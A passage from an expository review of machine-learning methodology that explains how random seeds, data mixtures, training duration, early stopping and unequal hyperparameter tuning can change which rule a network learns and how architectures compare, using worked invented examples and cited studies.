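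In the last two rows, a few centre-embedded statements made the networks learn the linear rule, while networks trained without any followed neither rule. This is surprising because such statements favour the hierarchical rule when they are common. Low accuracy can therefore mean that a network learned the linear rule or that it followed neither, and only scores near 0% indicate the linear rule.

Many runs also changed their behaviour during training while their in-distribution accuracy stayed constant. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

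TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where T is the set of checkpoints and |T| is their number. The invented scores below show what it captures. Both runs have five changes between checkpoints, so the sum is divided by five.

| Run | Accuracy at successive checkpoints | Sum of changes | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 60, 100, 100, 100 | 0 + 60 + 40 + 0 + 0 = 100 | 20 points |
| B | 0, 80, 20, 90, 30, 100 | 80 + 60 + 70 + 60 + 70 = 340 | 68 points |

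Both runs finish at 100%, but run B might have finished at 30% if training had stopped one checkpoint earlier. A single steady rise adds little to TV over a long run. With the 150 checkpoints that Qin and colleagues used, a rise from 0% to 100% gives a TV of only 0.67 points. TV can't distinguish one large swing from many small ones, and it misses any swing that begins and ends between two checkpoints.

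In all five mixtures of copied statements, the runs with low total variation finished at either 0% or 100%, while unstable runs finished in between. Qin and colleagues explain this as competition between the rules. The ambiguous questions don't favour either rule, but the copied statements do, and when nearly all of them favour the same rule, most runs settle on it. When the statements are mixed, some move the network toward one rule and some toward the other, and its behaviour on unfamiliar questions can swing back and forth. Some runs still settle on a rule, but chance determines which one.

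Runs with different seeds in a mixed condition therefore give different results because some have settled on different rules and others are still changing when training stops. The two clusters at 0% and 100% were clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. The evidence for competition comes from accuracy curves, not from identifying each rule inside the network, but competition explains why changing the copied statements changed both the outcome and its stability.

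A run can also be stable without learning either rule. Qin and colleagues kept all the copied statements centre-embedded and varied the number of distinct sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, runs were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences structured like those in training. With 5 to 20, runs were unstable, and with at least 50, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. So stable runs end near 0% or 100% only if the data are varied enough to prevent this kind of memorization.

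These results count against the conjecture that the solutions are equally attractive, at least as a general explanation. With the same architecture and training recipe, changing the data mix switched models from nearly always learning one rule to nearly always learning the other. McCoy and colleagues suggested that reducing the variability might require models with stronger inductive biases, but on this task changing the data was enough. The oscillating runs also don't fit well with the idea that runs settle in minima, because their behaviour kept changing after their training loss had levelled off.

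### Initial weights and example order

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of initial weights and example order by giving each its own seed. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on three tasks with every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 example orders, and on a fourth task with every combination of 15 of each, for 2,100 runs in total. Only the final layer, which contained 0.0006% of the network's parameters, had random initial weights.

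The table gives the standard deviation of in-distribution scores, in points on a 100-point scale. The last two columns give the average standard deviation among runs that shared one of the two seeds.

| Task | All runs | Same initial weights | Same example order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Entailment | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Sentiment | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

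Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two factors contribute about equally. If the effects added together, the variance left after fixing the initial weights and the variance left after fixing the order would sum to the total. In the table's results for the entailment task, they sum to about 88 (6.6² + 6.7²), while the total is 48 (6.9²). These figures imply that about 85% of the variance depended on the particular combination of weights and order, so an initialization that works well with one order may fail with another. However, each combination had only one run, so this share also includes any other randomness, such as dropout.

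Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst differed significantly on every task. But they picked the best and worst after ranking all the seeds. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the best with the worst would typically give a p-value of about 0.01, and five of their eight p-values are roughly what chance would produce. The other three are much smaller, so some of the differences are probably real. One set of initial weights also ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth.

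These results may not carry over to the choice between two rules. Dodge and colleagues measured only in-distribution scores, and on the three smaller data sets some runs failed to train and did little better than always giving the most common answer. Model size also matters, since Jordan found much more real variance between runs with the larger BERT than with the smaller one, which McCoy and colleagues used. The visual task described earlier shows that the order and grouping of examples can be enough to determine whether a run succeeds or fails out of distribution.

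### How long networks retain their initialization

A trained network may keep or lose the effects of its initial weights, depending on how it was trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after multiplying their random initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They used the term "initialization memory" for the resulting spread in average test accuracy.

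With plain stochastic gradient descent (the basic method of changing weights in small steps), a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, average accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. All these networks fitted over 99.5% of the training examples. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the spread. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the spread was 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

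Das and colleagues explain this by measuring training in units other than passes through the data. For plain gradient descent, they propose that forgetting depends on

(1/b) Σ η_k²,

where b is the number of examples in each batch and η_k is the learning rate at step k. Raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies this quantity by 100, while extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes multiplies it by only about 17. Larger batches slow forgetting twice over, because they increase b and reduce the number of steps in each pass. In the experiments, a tenfold increase in learning rate cut the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points with batches of 16, but left 23.8 points with batches of 128.

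This result concerns the scale of the initial weights. Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each scale, so two seeds could still lead to different rules under a training recipe with no initialization memory. Qin and colleagues did find that different seeds led to different rules when they trained with Adam.

Traces of the seed itself can also survive. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which token each network ranked as most likely to come next. In one network with 1.2 billion weights, a single token ranked first for up to 6.4% of sequences, though the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. With another seed, a different token ranked first for up to 10.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to activation functions and attention, which push the network's internal representations toward a common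 direction set by the random weights. The effect was far weaker in a small network of the LLaMA-2 design, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of sequences and the most frequent top-ranked token changed with sequence length.

Li and colleagues report that these preferences persist through extensive training and can be used to identify a network's initialization. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 findings, because a network may retain enough of its initial weights to be identifiable even if those weights no longer affect its accuracy. Neither study tested whether what remains of the initialization influences which of two rules a network learns.

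### Weak bias and competing signals

When the runs of an architecture disagree, it is tempting to conclude that the architecture has a weak bias. A simple model shows why this doesn't follow. Let b be the strength of the learner's bias toward the hierarchical rule, s the net support for that rule in the data, and σ the standard deviation of the chance effects of the seed. If a run learns the hierarchical rule whenever the sum of bias, support and chance is above zero, and the chance effects follow a normal distribution, then

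success rate = Φ((b + s)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A success rate of 50% could mean that b and s are both zero. It could equally mean that b is 2 and s is −2, so a strong bias and contrary data cancel out. The model ignores oscillation and runs that learn neither rule, but it shows that a single data set can't separate the bias from the data's support.

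Runs may disagree because the architecture's bias is weak relative to chance or because the data contain competing signals. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can train many seeds of each architecture on several versions of the data, ranging from strong support for one rule to strong support for the other. The versions should have the same number of examples and a similar variety of sentence structures, since Qin and colleagues found that variety has its own effect. The most informative version supports neither rule. If each run settles on a rule there but the runs still disagree, the bias is weak relative to chance. If they agree there but disagree on mixed data, competing signals are responsible. If they still disagree there, but less than on mixed data, both contribute. Total variation also helps, because frequent switching between rules suggests competing signals, while stable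 disagreement is possible under either explanation.

Qin and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the copying task and training on the ambiguous questions alone. The model did not learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 seeds. The successes on the original data therefore depended on the copied statements, although removing them also made the training set smaller.

For BERT, one could remove from MNLI all 2,419 pairs that support or contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, then fine-tune another 100 runs. A control group of runs would train on MNLI with the same number of other pairs removed. If accuracy on the subject-object swaps varied just as much without the overlap pairs, competition between those pairs could not be the cause of the variation. The test would be imperfect because other entailed pairs in MNLI also tend to share many words and could support a milder form of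 the same heuristic.

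## Training duration and the choice of checkpoint

The rule a network follows can depend on when training stops as well as on its random seed. The clearest example comes from two studies of transformers. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained transformers on the question-formation and tense data described earlier and concluded that they tend to learn linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on the same data for longer and found that, at a suitable depth, most of them learned the hierarchical rule.

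### The reversal on the grammar tasks

Petty and Frank compared transformers with recurrent networks on four tasks, with ten seeds per architecture. On new questions of the training type, every architecture averaged at least 95% of whole sentences right. On the withheld type, the transformers had a median first-word accuracy of 0.03%, the lowest of any architecture, while a GRU with one type of attention had a median of 32.9%. The transformers also followed linear rules when they had to change a verb's tense, insert "not" or work out whom "himself" refers to. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers prefer linear rules even more strongly than recurrent networks do.

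Every run used the same stopping rule, so more seeds would not have exposed a problem. The result looked sound because the ten transformer runs hardly differed on question formation and changing the learning rate made no difference.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on question formation and tense inflection for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth. In-distribution accuracy levelled off early, but out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising long after that. At the best depth it reached an average of about 80%, with several runs nearly perfect, whereas earlier studies had reported less than 20% on these tasks. If Murty and colleagues had stopped training when in-distribution accuracy levelled off, the average would have been below 40% on question formation and below 50% on tense inflection. Out-of-distribution accuracy also rose late on a third task,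 closing nested brackets, where training lasted 400,000 steps. They named this late rise structural grokking.

They blame the earlier failures on stopping too early and, in part, on using networks of the wrong depth. But the two experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Petty and Frank | Murty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 2 to 10 |
| Numbers representing each token | 128 | 512 |
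| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW, a version of Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Errors counted in training | Output sentence only | Every token |
| Training length | Up to 100 passes, with early stopping | 300,000 steps |
| Runs | 10 | 10 at each depth |

Petty and Frank do not report how many steps their runs took. Their upper limit was generous, since 300,000 steps amount to only 24 passes through the data at the batch size Ahuja and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment, but early stopping ended training too soon. Early stopping may not explain the whole difference, though. If the average for Murty and colleagues' runs at that point was near 40%, their transformers were already doing far better than Petty and Frank's.

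### Depth and tree structure

Murty and colleagues counted the seeds at each depth whose out-of-distribution accuracy eventually crossed 80%. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks, so the success rate follows an inverted U as depth increases. Ahuja and colleagues followed this work in using six layers for question formation and four for tense. On this account, Petty and Frank's three-layer transformers were too shallow.

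The count is lenient because a run that oscillates, as some did in Qin and colleagues' experiments, can cross 80%, fall back and still be counted. The deepest networks may need more than 300,000 steps, so stopping too soon may also explain part of the decline at greater depth.

To find out what distinguished the successful depths, Murty and colleagues measured how tree-like each network's calculations were. In a tree-structured calculation, a network combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, so its representation of a phrase depends only on the words inside it. They found the binary tree that best approximated what the transformer did with each sentence and scored how close the approximation was. The score uses only training sentences, so calculating it requires no out-of-distribution data.

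On both grammar tasks, the score was highest at the depth that generalized best. The overall size of the weights and the sparsity of attention (how much it concentrates on a few tokens) grew at every depth and did not indicate which depth was best. But the comparison covered only three depths per task: the shallowest, the best and the deepest with any success. It shows that the score can pick out a good depth, but not that it can predict whether a particular run will succeed.

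The best-fitting trees also came close to the correct parses in every network, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. Networks of the best depth differed from the others in that their calculations followed a tree more closely.

### Two kinds of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the word "grokking" in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One table was for division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. A network trained on half the entries fitted them within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of it right.

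The withheld entries were a random half of the same table, so the accuracy that improved late was in-distribution. Before the improvement, checking those entries would have shown that the network had only memorized its training data. In structural grokking, accuracy on held-out sentences of the training type reaches its ceiling before the late change, so the usual check does not reveal that a change is still to come.

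The delay depends heavily on the data and the training method. For one operation that Power and colleagues studied, when the training set covered 25–30% of the operation's table, removing 1% of the table from it raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes they tried.

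In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss vary with the size of the weights. According to the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), grokking also occurs in linear estimators, where researchers can predict the delay from the sample size, the regularization and the geometry of the problem. A late change in test performance is therefore not in itself evidence about an architecture.

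### Whether the training objective explains the reversal

Ahuja and colleagues offer the training objective as a different explanation for the disagreement about transformers. Petty and Frank used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which counts only errors on the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues used ordinary language modelling. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with each objective for the same 300,000 steps, using five seeds. On question formation, language modelling gave an average of about 75%, and some seeds reached 100%. The sequence-to-sequence networks did much worse, and none reached 100%.

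These negative results held across different depths, widths and numbers of attention heads. The best average on question formation without full language modelling was 60%, from a 12-layer network trained with the prefix objective. Three of its five seeds generalized perfectly. The 60% may be partly luck, since it is the best result from many settings.

Neither longer training alone nor language modelling with early stopping would therefore likely have reversed Petty and Frank's result. In these experiments, transformers learned the hierarchical rule reliably only when they were trained on language modelling and for longer, so Murty's and Ahuja's explanations are each incomplete on their own.

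Ahuja and colleagues also trained a GRU. Like the transformer, it learned the hierarchical rule on question formation with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. Murty and colleagues trained no recurrent networks. The later work overturns the claim that transformers always generalize linearly, but it doesn't show that they favour hierarchical rules more than recurrent networks do.

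### How early stopping hides a late change

With early stopping, a researcher regularly tests a network on held-out in-distribution examples and ends training once the score has not improved for a set number of tests, called the patience. This works well when the held-out examples resemble those the network will face. On ambiguous data, however, the score reaches its ceiling as soon as the network has learned either rule. Training ends shortly afterwards, which favours whichever rule the network learns faster.

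Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, measured the effect of early stopping on COGS, a task in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas and is tested on new combinations of familiar words and structures. The designers of COGS had reported 35% out-of-distribution accuracy for a transformer. They had tested the network every 500 steps with a patience of five, so training could end 2,500 steps after the last improvement. Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, and accuracy rose to 65%. Because they changed nothing else, their result is cleaner evidence about stopping than the comparison between Petty and Frank's experiment and Murty's.

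Further changes to the learning rate, the loss and the scaling of the network's inputs raised accuracy to 81%. In-distribution accuracy did not show these differences. It was 100% with each of three ways of scaling the inputs, while out-of-distribution accuracy averaged 62%, 78% and 80%. Early stopping also made the original result sensitive to the seed. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

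On PCFG, a task involving list operations such as copying and reversing, Csordás and colleagues increased training from 25 passes over the data to about 237. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer inputs and from 72% to 87% on new combinations of operations. The gain seems to have required a change of input scaling as well as longer training, although they credit the training alone. With the standard scaling used in the earlier work, their long runs averaged only 47% on longer inputs, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

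Using out-of-distribution examples to decide when to stop training does not solve the problem if the researcher monitors loss instead of accuracy. Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy could rise together, because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Suppose a network gets five of ten answers right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, is 0.86. Later it gets eight right, each with a probability of 0.99, but gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.001 on the other two. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, but the loss has also risen, to 1.39, so early stopping on loss would keep the earlier, less accurate checkpoint.

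A plateau in in-distribution error is equally weak evidence that nothing else will change with further training. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) infers from such a plateau that longer training is unlikely to alter out-of-distribution behaviour. This may be true of the task it studies, but measuring out-of-distribution error at the same checkpoints would test it directly.

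Training for a fixed time avoids early stopping but can still end too soon. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The data fitted two rules. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also be properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy within 900,000 training examples, but when training ended at one million, only 53% of the networks had settled near either rule. Some of the rest followed a cruder rule based on the first bracket.

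The transformers that settled on nesting often did so long after mastering the training distribution. One-layer transformers never learned nesting, and two-layer ones favoured it more than three-layer ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also trained LSTMs, all of which scored above 60% on strings where the rules disagree, and concluded that LSTMs are intrinsically hierarchical while transformers are not. But the transformers may only have been slower, since nesting takes them longer to learn and many hadn't settled on a rule. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers.

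### When longer training makes generalization worse

Generalization can peak and then decline during training, so training for as long as possible is not always best. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens, then tested them on texts two to four times as long. With weight decay, performance on the longer texts peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training at 80,000 steps.

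Vasylenko and colleagues describe the decline on long texts as overfitting to the training length. Networks trained with a modified form of dropout, which randomly removes parts of a network's internal signals during training, declined much less. Buitrago and Gu had already reported the same problem in recurrent networks with linear updates, so it isn't confined to transformers. Weight decay helped networks generalize on arithmetic tables but hastened the decline on long texts, so researchers can't assume that a method that speeds up one late change will protect against another.

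Grokking can reverse if training continues. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports that networks trained without weight decay stopped generalizing after about ten million steps. A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), distinguishes this from an earlier finding that grokked networks stop generalizing when retrained on a smaller data set. In the new experiments, the data stayed the same and only the duration changed.

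Fine-tuning can produce similar declines. In *DemoPSD* (2026), two methods of fine-tuning a language model, SDPO and DemoPSD, started with similar accuracy on graduate-level science questions unlike those in training. SDPO's accuracy peaked early and then fell, from 40.45% to 28.62% in chemistry. DemoPSD's accuracy stayed stable and finished 7.91 points higher on average. A comparison early in training would have found little difference between them.

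Performance sometimes rises and falls repeatedly during training. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes transformers trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. Their accuracy fluctuated widely on additions of 17 to 32 digits but remained stable on shorter ones. Csordás and colleagues found that some transformers' accuracy dropped to zero partway through training and never recovered.

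### Choosing where to stop

When two architectures' learning curves cross, which one scores higher depends on the stopping rule. In the invented example below, architecture A improves quickly and then levels off, while B changes late. The scores are average out-of-distribution accuracies over many seeds, and each training step takes twice as much computation for B as for A.

| Steps | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
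|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 55% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The curves cross at about 170,000 steps. Suppose that both architectures reach 100% in-distribution accuracy just before 50,000 steps, and that A reaches a certain low training loss at 150,000 steps and B at 200,000. Six reasonable-looking rules then divide evenly:

| Stopping rule | A | B | Winner |
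|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on in-distribution accuracy, at 50,000 steps | 45% | 0% | A |
| Equal steps: 100,000 each | 55% | 10% | A |
| Equal steps: 300,000 each | 60% | 90% | B |
| Equal compute: 300,000 steps of A, 150,000 of B | 60% | 50% | A |
| Equal training loss | 60% | 75% | B |
| Out-of-distribution score changes by less than 2 points in 100,000 steps | 60% | 90% | B |

Training two architectures for the same number of steps shows them the same number of examples if the batch sizes match, but one may need more steps to reach a similar stage. Matching compute suits practical questions, such as which architecture to use on a given compute budget. It is less suitable for questions about bias, because a faster implementation of one architecture could change which performs better without changing anything that architecture learns.

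Choosing checkpoints with equal loss is meant to compare networks that have learned the training data equally well. But once two networks get every in-distribution example right, small differences in loss mostly reflect confidence. When more than one rule fits the data, loss also can't show how close a network is to switching from one rule to another.

Training until the out-of-distribution score plateaus comes closest to measuring the score that training eventually reaches, but the required length of the plateau matters. If the rule required only 25,000 steps without a two-point change, B's training would stop at 50,000 steps with a score of 0%, and A would score higher. Power and colleagues' division network stayed near chance for far longer than that before it improved. The rule also uses out-of-distribution data, which is acceptable for measuring bias but not for estimating how well a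 network would do without those data during development.

No single rule for choosing a checkpoint suits every purpose, so it is better to publish the whole curve for each architecture and say which part supports the conclusion. The individual runs should also be shown, because an average that climbs smoothly from 0% to 90% could come from runs that each jump suddenly at a different time. In that case, the median number of steps before a run changes rules is more informative than the average score, and researchers can calculate it as long as more than half of the runs change.

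### Whether a late preference belongs to the architecture

Murty and colleagues take their result as evidence that transformers may have stronger inductive biases than researchers had believed. It is reasonable to count a late preference as a bias, because repeating ambiguous questions adds no information about which rule is correct. If a network switches rules, something besides those questions must be responsible. By the same argument, the early preference for the linear rule is also a bias. The two are compatible if bias depends on training time.

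However, the training set also contains the copied statements, which can favour one rule. Longer training may give them more time to affect how the network forms questions, in which case part of the late preference comes from the data.

Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads in their transformers, the units that carry out attention in each layer. After 15,000 steps, one network scored 30% on the withheld questions. With one set of heads switched off it scored 100%, and with another it scored 0% while still getting the in-distribution questions right. A subnetwork that followed the linear rule became detectable at about 6,000 steps and one that followed the hierarchical rule at about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both usually remained detectable until the end of training. The researchers found neither subnetwork when they applied the same procedure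 to untrained networks, so the procedure had not simply created them.

The late change therefore looks like a shift in the balance between two existing solutions. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) similarly concludes that transformers that combine facts form the pathway they use for correct answers early, and that later training gradually brings more facts into it. However, the evidence from Ahuja and colleagues is not conclusive. Networks with a single attention head per layer also generalized fairly well, averaging about 70%, but the procedure generally failed to find either subnetwork in them.

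Even if a preference that appears late in training is a real bias, it may not come from the architecture. The GRU and the transformer both learned the hierarchical rule when trained on language modelling, which suggests that the objective is an important source of the preference. Duration also matters in pretraining, where the amount of text changes which kinds of rule the language model RoBERTa prefers. To attribute a late preference to the architecture, an experimenter would have to show that the two architectures still differ when trained with the same objective and data well past the point where their behaviour changes.

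The weight a late preference deserves also depends on the question. Someone choosing an architecture for a system that will train for a long time may care more about the rule it eventually learns than the one it learns first. Chomsky's argument about children, however, depends on how much experience they have. A transformer that learns the hierarchical rule only after 24 passes through 100,000 examples shows that a learner without a built-in grammar can learn the rule, but not that it could learn it from the experience a child has.

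## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

Training for longer does not help a network whose learning rate is badly wrong. Researchers therefore usually try several hyperparameter settings for each architecture and report the best result. The number of settings tried is the tuning budget. The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, so an architecture can appear better only because researchers tried more settings for it. Even with equal budgets, an architecture that works with many settings has an advantage over one that works with few.

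### How tuning creates an apparent difference

Suppose that a share p of all settings lets an architecture solve a task. If a researcher tries n settings at random, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the invented example below, both architectures can solve the task perfectly, but A works with far fewer settings than B.

| Random trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
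| A: 5% of settings work | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| B: 60% of settings work | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | about 1 | about 1 |

With ten trials each, the researcher has a 60% chance of finding no working setting for A and is almost certain to find one for B. This could lead them to conclude wrongly that only B can solve the task. With 60 trials, the chance of this mistake falls to about 5%.

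Unequal tuning budgets can create the same gap between identical architectures. If 5% of settings work for both, and a researcher tries 60 random settings for a new design but only ten for the baseline, the probability of finding at least one that works is 0.95 for the new design and 0.40 for the baseline. As with early stopping, running more seeds would not reveal the problem, because a bad setting fails with every seed.

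Real scores usually vary by degree. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the best validation score a researcher should expect after n random trials, where the validation score is the one used to choose between settings:

E[best of n] = Σ_v v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

Here V is the score of one random trial, and the sum runs over every possible score v. The term P(V ≤ v)ⁿ is the probability that all n trials score at most v. Subtracting P(V < v)ⁿ leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The researcher estimates both probabilities from completed trials, so drawing the whole curve requires no further training.

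For example, suppose four trials scored 30, 35, 35 and 40. For n = 2, the best score is 30, 35 or 40 with probability 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.4375 respectively, so the expected best score is 36.9. For n = 1, the formula gives the mean, 35.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is true of random search but not of tuning by hand or with a program that learns from earlier trials. It also can't predict what would happen with more trials than the researcher has run.

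*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimate is biased downward. In the example, the formula includes pairs that count the same trial twice, such as the 30 with itself. Averaging the best score over the six pairs of different trials gives an unbiased estimate of 37.5.

The error is largest for an architecture that rarely works. If 5% of settings work, the true probability that the best of 20 trials works is 0.64, but applying the formula to 20 completed trials gives an average estimate of 0.48. If 60% work, both figures are almost 1. The biased formula would therefore exaggerate the gap between A and B.

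### Rankings that change with the budget

Dodge and colleagues compared a convolutional network with logistic regression, a much simpler method based on word counts, on sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each model. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with budgets of up to ten trials, but the network overtook it with larger budgets. The best settings reached 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

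Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal for ELMo, a pretrained network whose output other networks can use as input. Peters and colleagues had reported that keeping ELMo's weights fixed worked better than fine-tuning them. Dodge and colleagues got the same result with tuning budgets of about six hours to a day, but fine-tuning did better with ten days. With less than two hours, simpler word representations did better than ELMo in either form.

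Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning went into published results. The designers of SciTail, a natural language inference data set, had reported that their own network, DGEM, outperformed three other models. Random search took about two trials to match the published score of the simplest model and about 20 to match DGEM's. With larger budgets, every model scored well above its published result, and the best model depended on the budget. These results would make sense if the designers had tuned DGEM more than the other models, but the trial counts depend on the ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose to search, because the original paper did not describe its tuning.

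In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of tuning trials and 8% the ranges searched. Without those last two details, a reader can't tell how much of a reported difference could come from tuning.

### Two reassessments of published architectures

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic program to tune three recurrent architectures: the LSTM, which dates from 1997; the recurrent highway network (RHN); and NAS, a design that another program had found by searching thousands of candidates. The RHN and NAS had both outperformed LSTMs in earlier publications.

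The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts the next word, so lower is better. The networks had about 24 million weights, except the earlier LSTM, which had 28 million. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are collections of English text.

| Architecture | Earlier result, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
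| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first on Penn Treebank. Its perplexity fell by 10.7, compared with 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues suggest that the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they consider nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a well-tuned standard LSTM could beat more complex designs.

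Settings tuned on one data set did not carry over well to another. A one-layer LSTM with settings chosen for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 when tuned on Wikitext-2. That difference of about ten points is as large as the gap between the LSTM and the RHN.

However, the LSTM also had an advantage in this comparison. At this size, Melis and colleagues tried it with one, two and four layers, but tried NAS with only one. On Penn Treebank, the one-layer LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, a gap well below the 1.0 that they consider reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS there depends on choosing the best of three depths, but on Wikitext-2 it beat NAS at every depth. On a third data set, where the task was to predict individual characters, the LSTM and RHN were almost tied. Melis and colleagues concluded that the three architectures have similar capacities and differ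 mainly in how easily they train and how well regularization suits them.

Tuning a typical model took about 1,500 trials. For one four-layer LSTM, most settings did well if each of the six hyperparameters fell within a window around its best value that covered about a fifth of its range, but results deteriorated quickly outside that region. Only one in 15,625 (5⁶) random settings would fall inside a region of that size. When several hyperparameters matter at once, far fewer than 5% of settings can therefore be good, and random search may have almost no chance of finding one where a program that learns from earlier trials succeeds.

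In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 40 published modifications to the transformer in one codebase and generally kept the hyperparameters fixed. Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did tended to be small changes, such as a different activation function, changes that made the network larger or slower, or changes that had originated in the codebase they used.

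Mistakes in the new implementations could explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The success of modifications from the same codebase suggests that small implementation details matter, but those modifications may also have suited the codebase's standard hyperparameters.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, had a loss of 2.40 with the standard settings, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. To find out whether tuning would help, they tried 25 further configurations, and 23 still underperformed. This is evidence that good settings are not common, but if 5% of settings were good, 25 random trials would miss all of them about 28%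 of the time.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 newer modifications and networks of 1.2 billion weights. Only two modifications were significantly better than the baseline after correcting for the number of tests. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train with any of three seeds when they enlarged the network to three billion weights and kept the same settings. They acknowledge that a different recipe might have prevented this.

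They nevertheless oppose tuning each modification separately, because that would reintroduce the tuning differences that a shared recipe removes. A shared recipe tests whether a modification helps when someone adds it to an existing system and changes nothing else. But it treats the designs unequally if people developed the standard settings on networks close to the baseline. The result then partly measures how similar the settings each modification needs are to the baseline's.

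### Learning rates on associative recall

Tuning also affects claims about what newer recurrent networks can remember. In associative recall, a network reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. After reading "A 6, I 9, C 7", for example, it should answer "7" when given "C". The pairings change in every sequence, so the network can't memorize them during training.

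Arora and colleagues argued in 2023 that new recurrent models could solve a version of associative recall with several queries only if their width (the number of values representing each token) roughly matched the sequence length. Transformers solved it perfectly at every width. Such a limit is plausible because a recurrent network's state has a fixed size.

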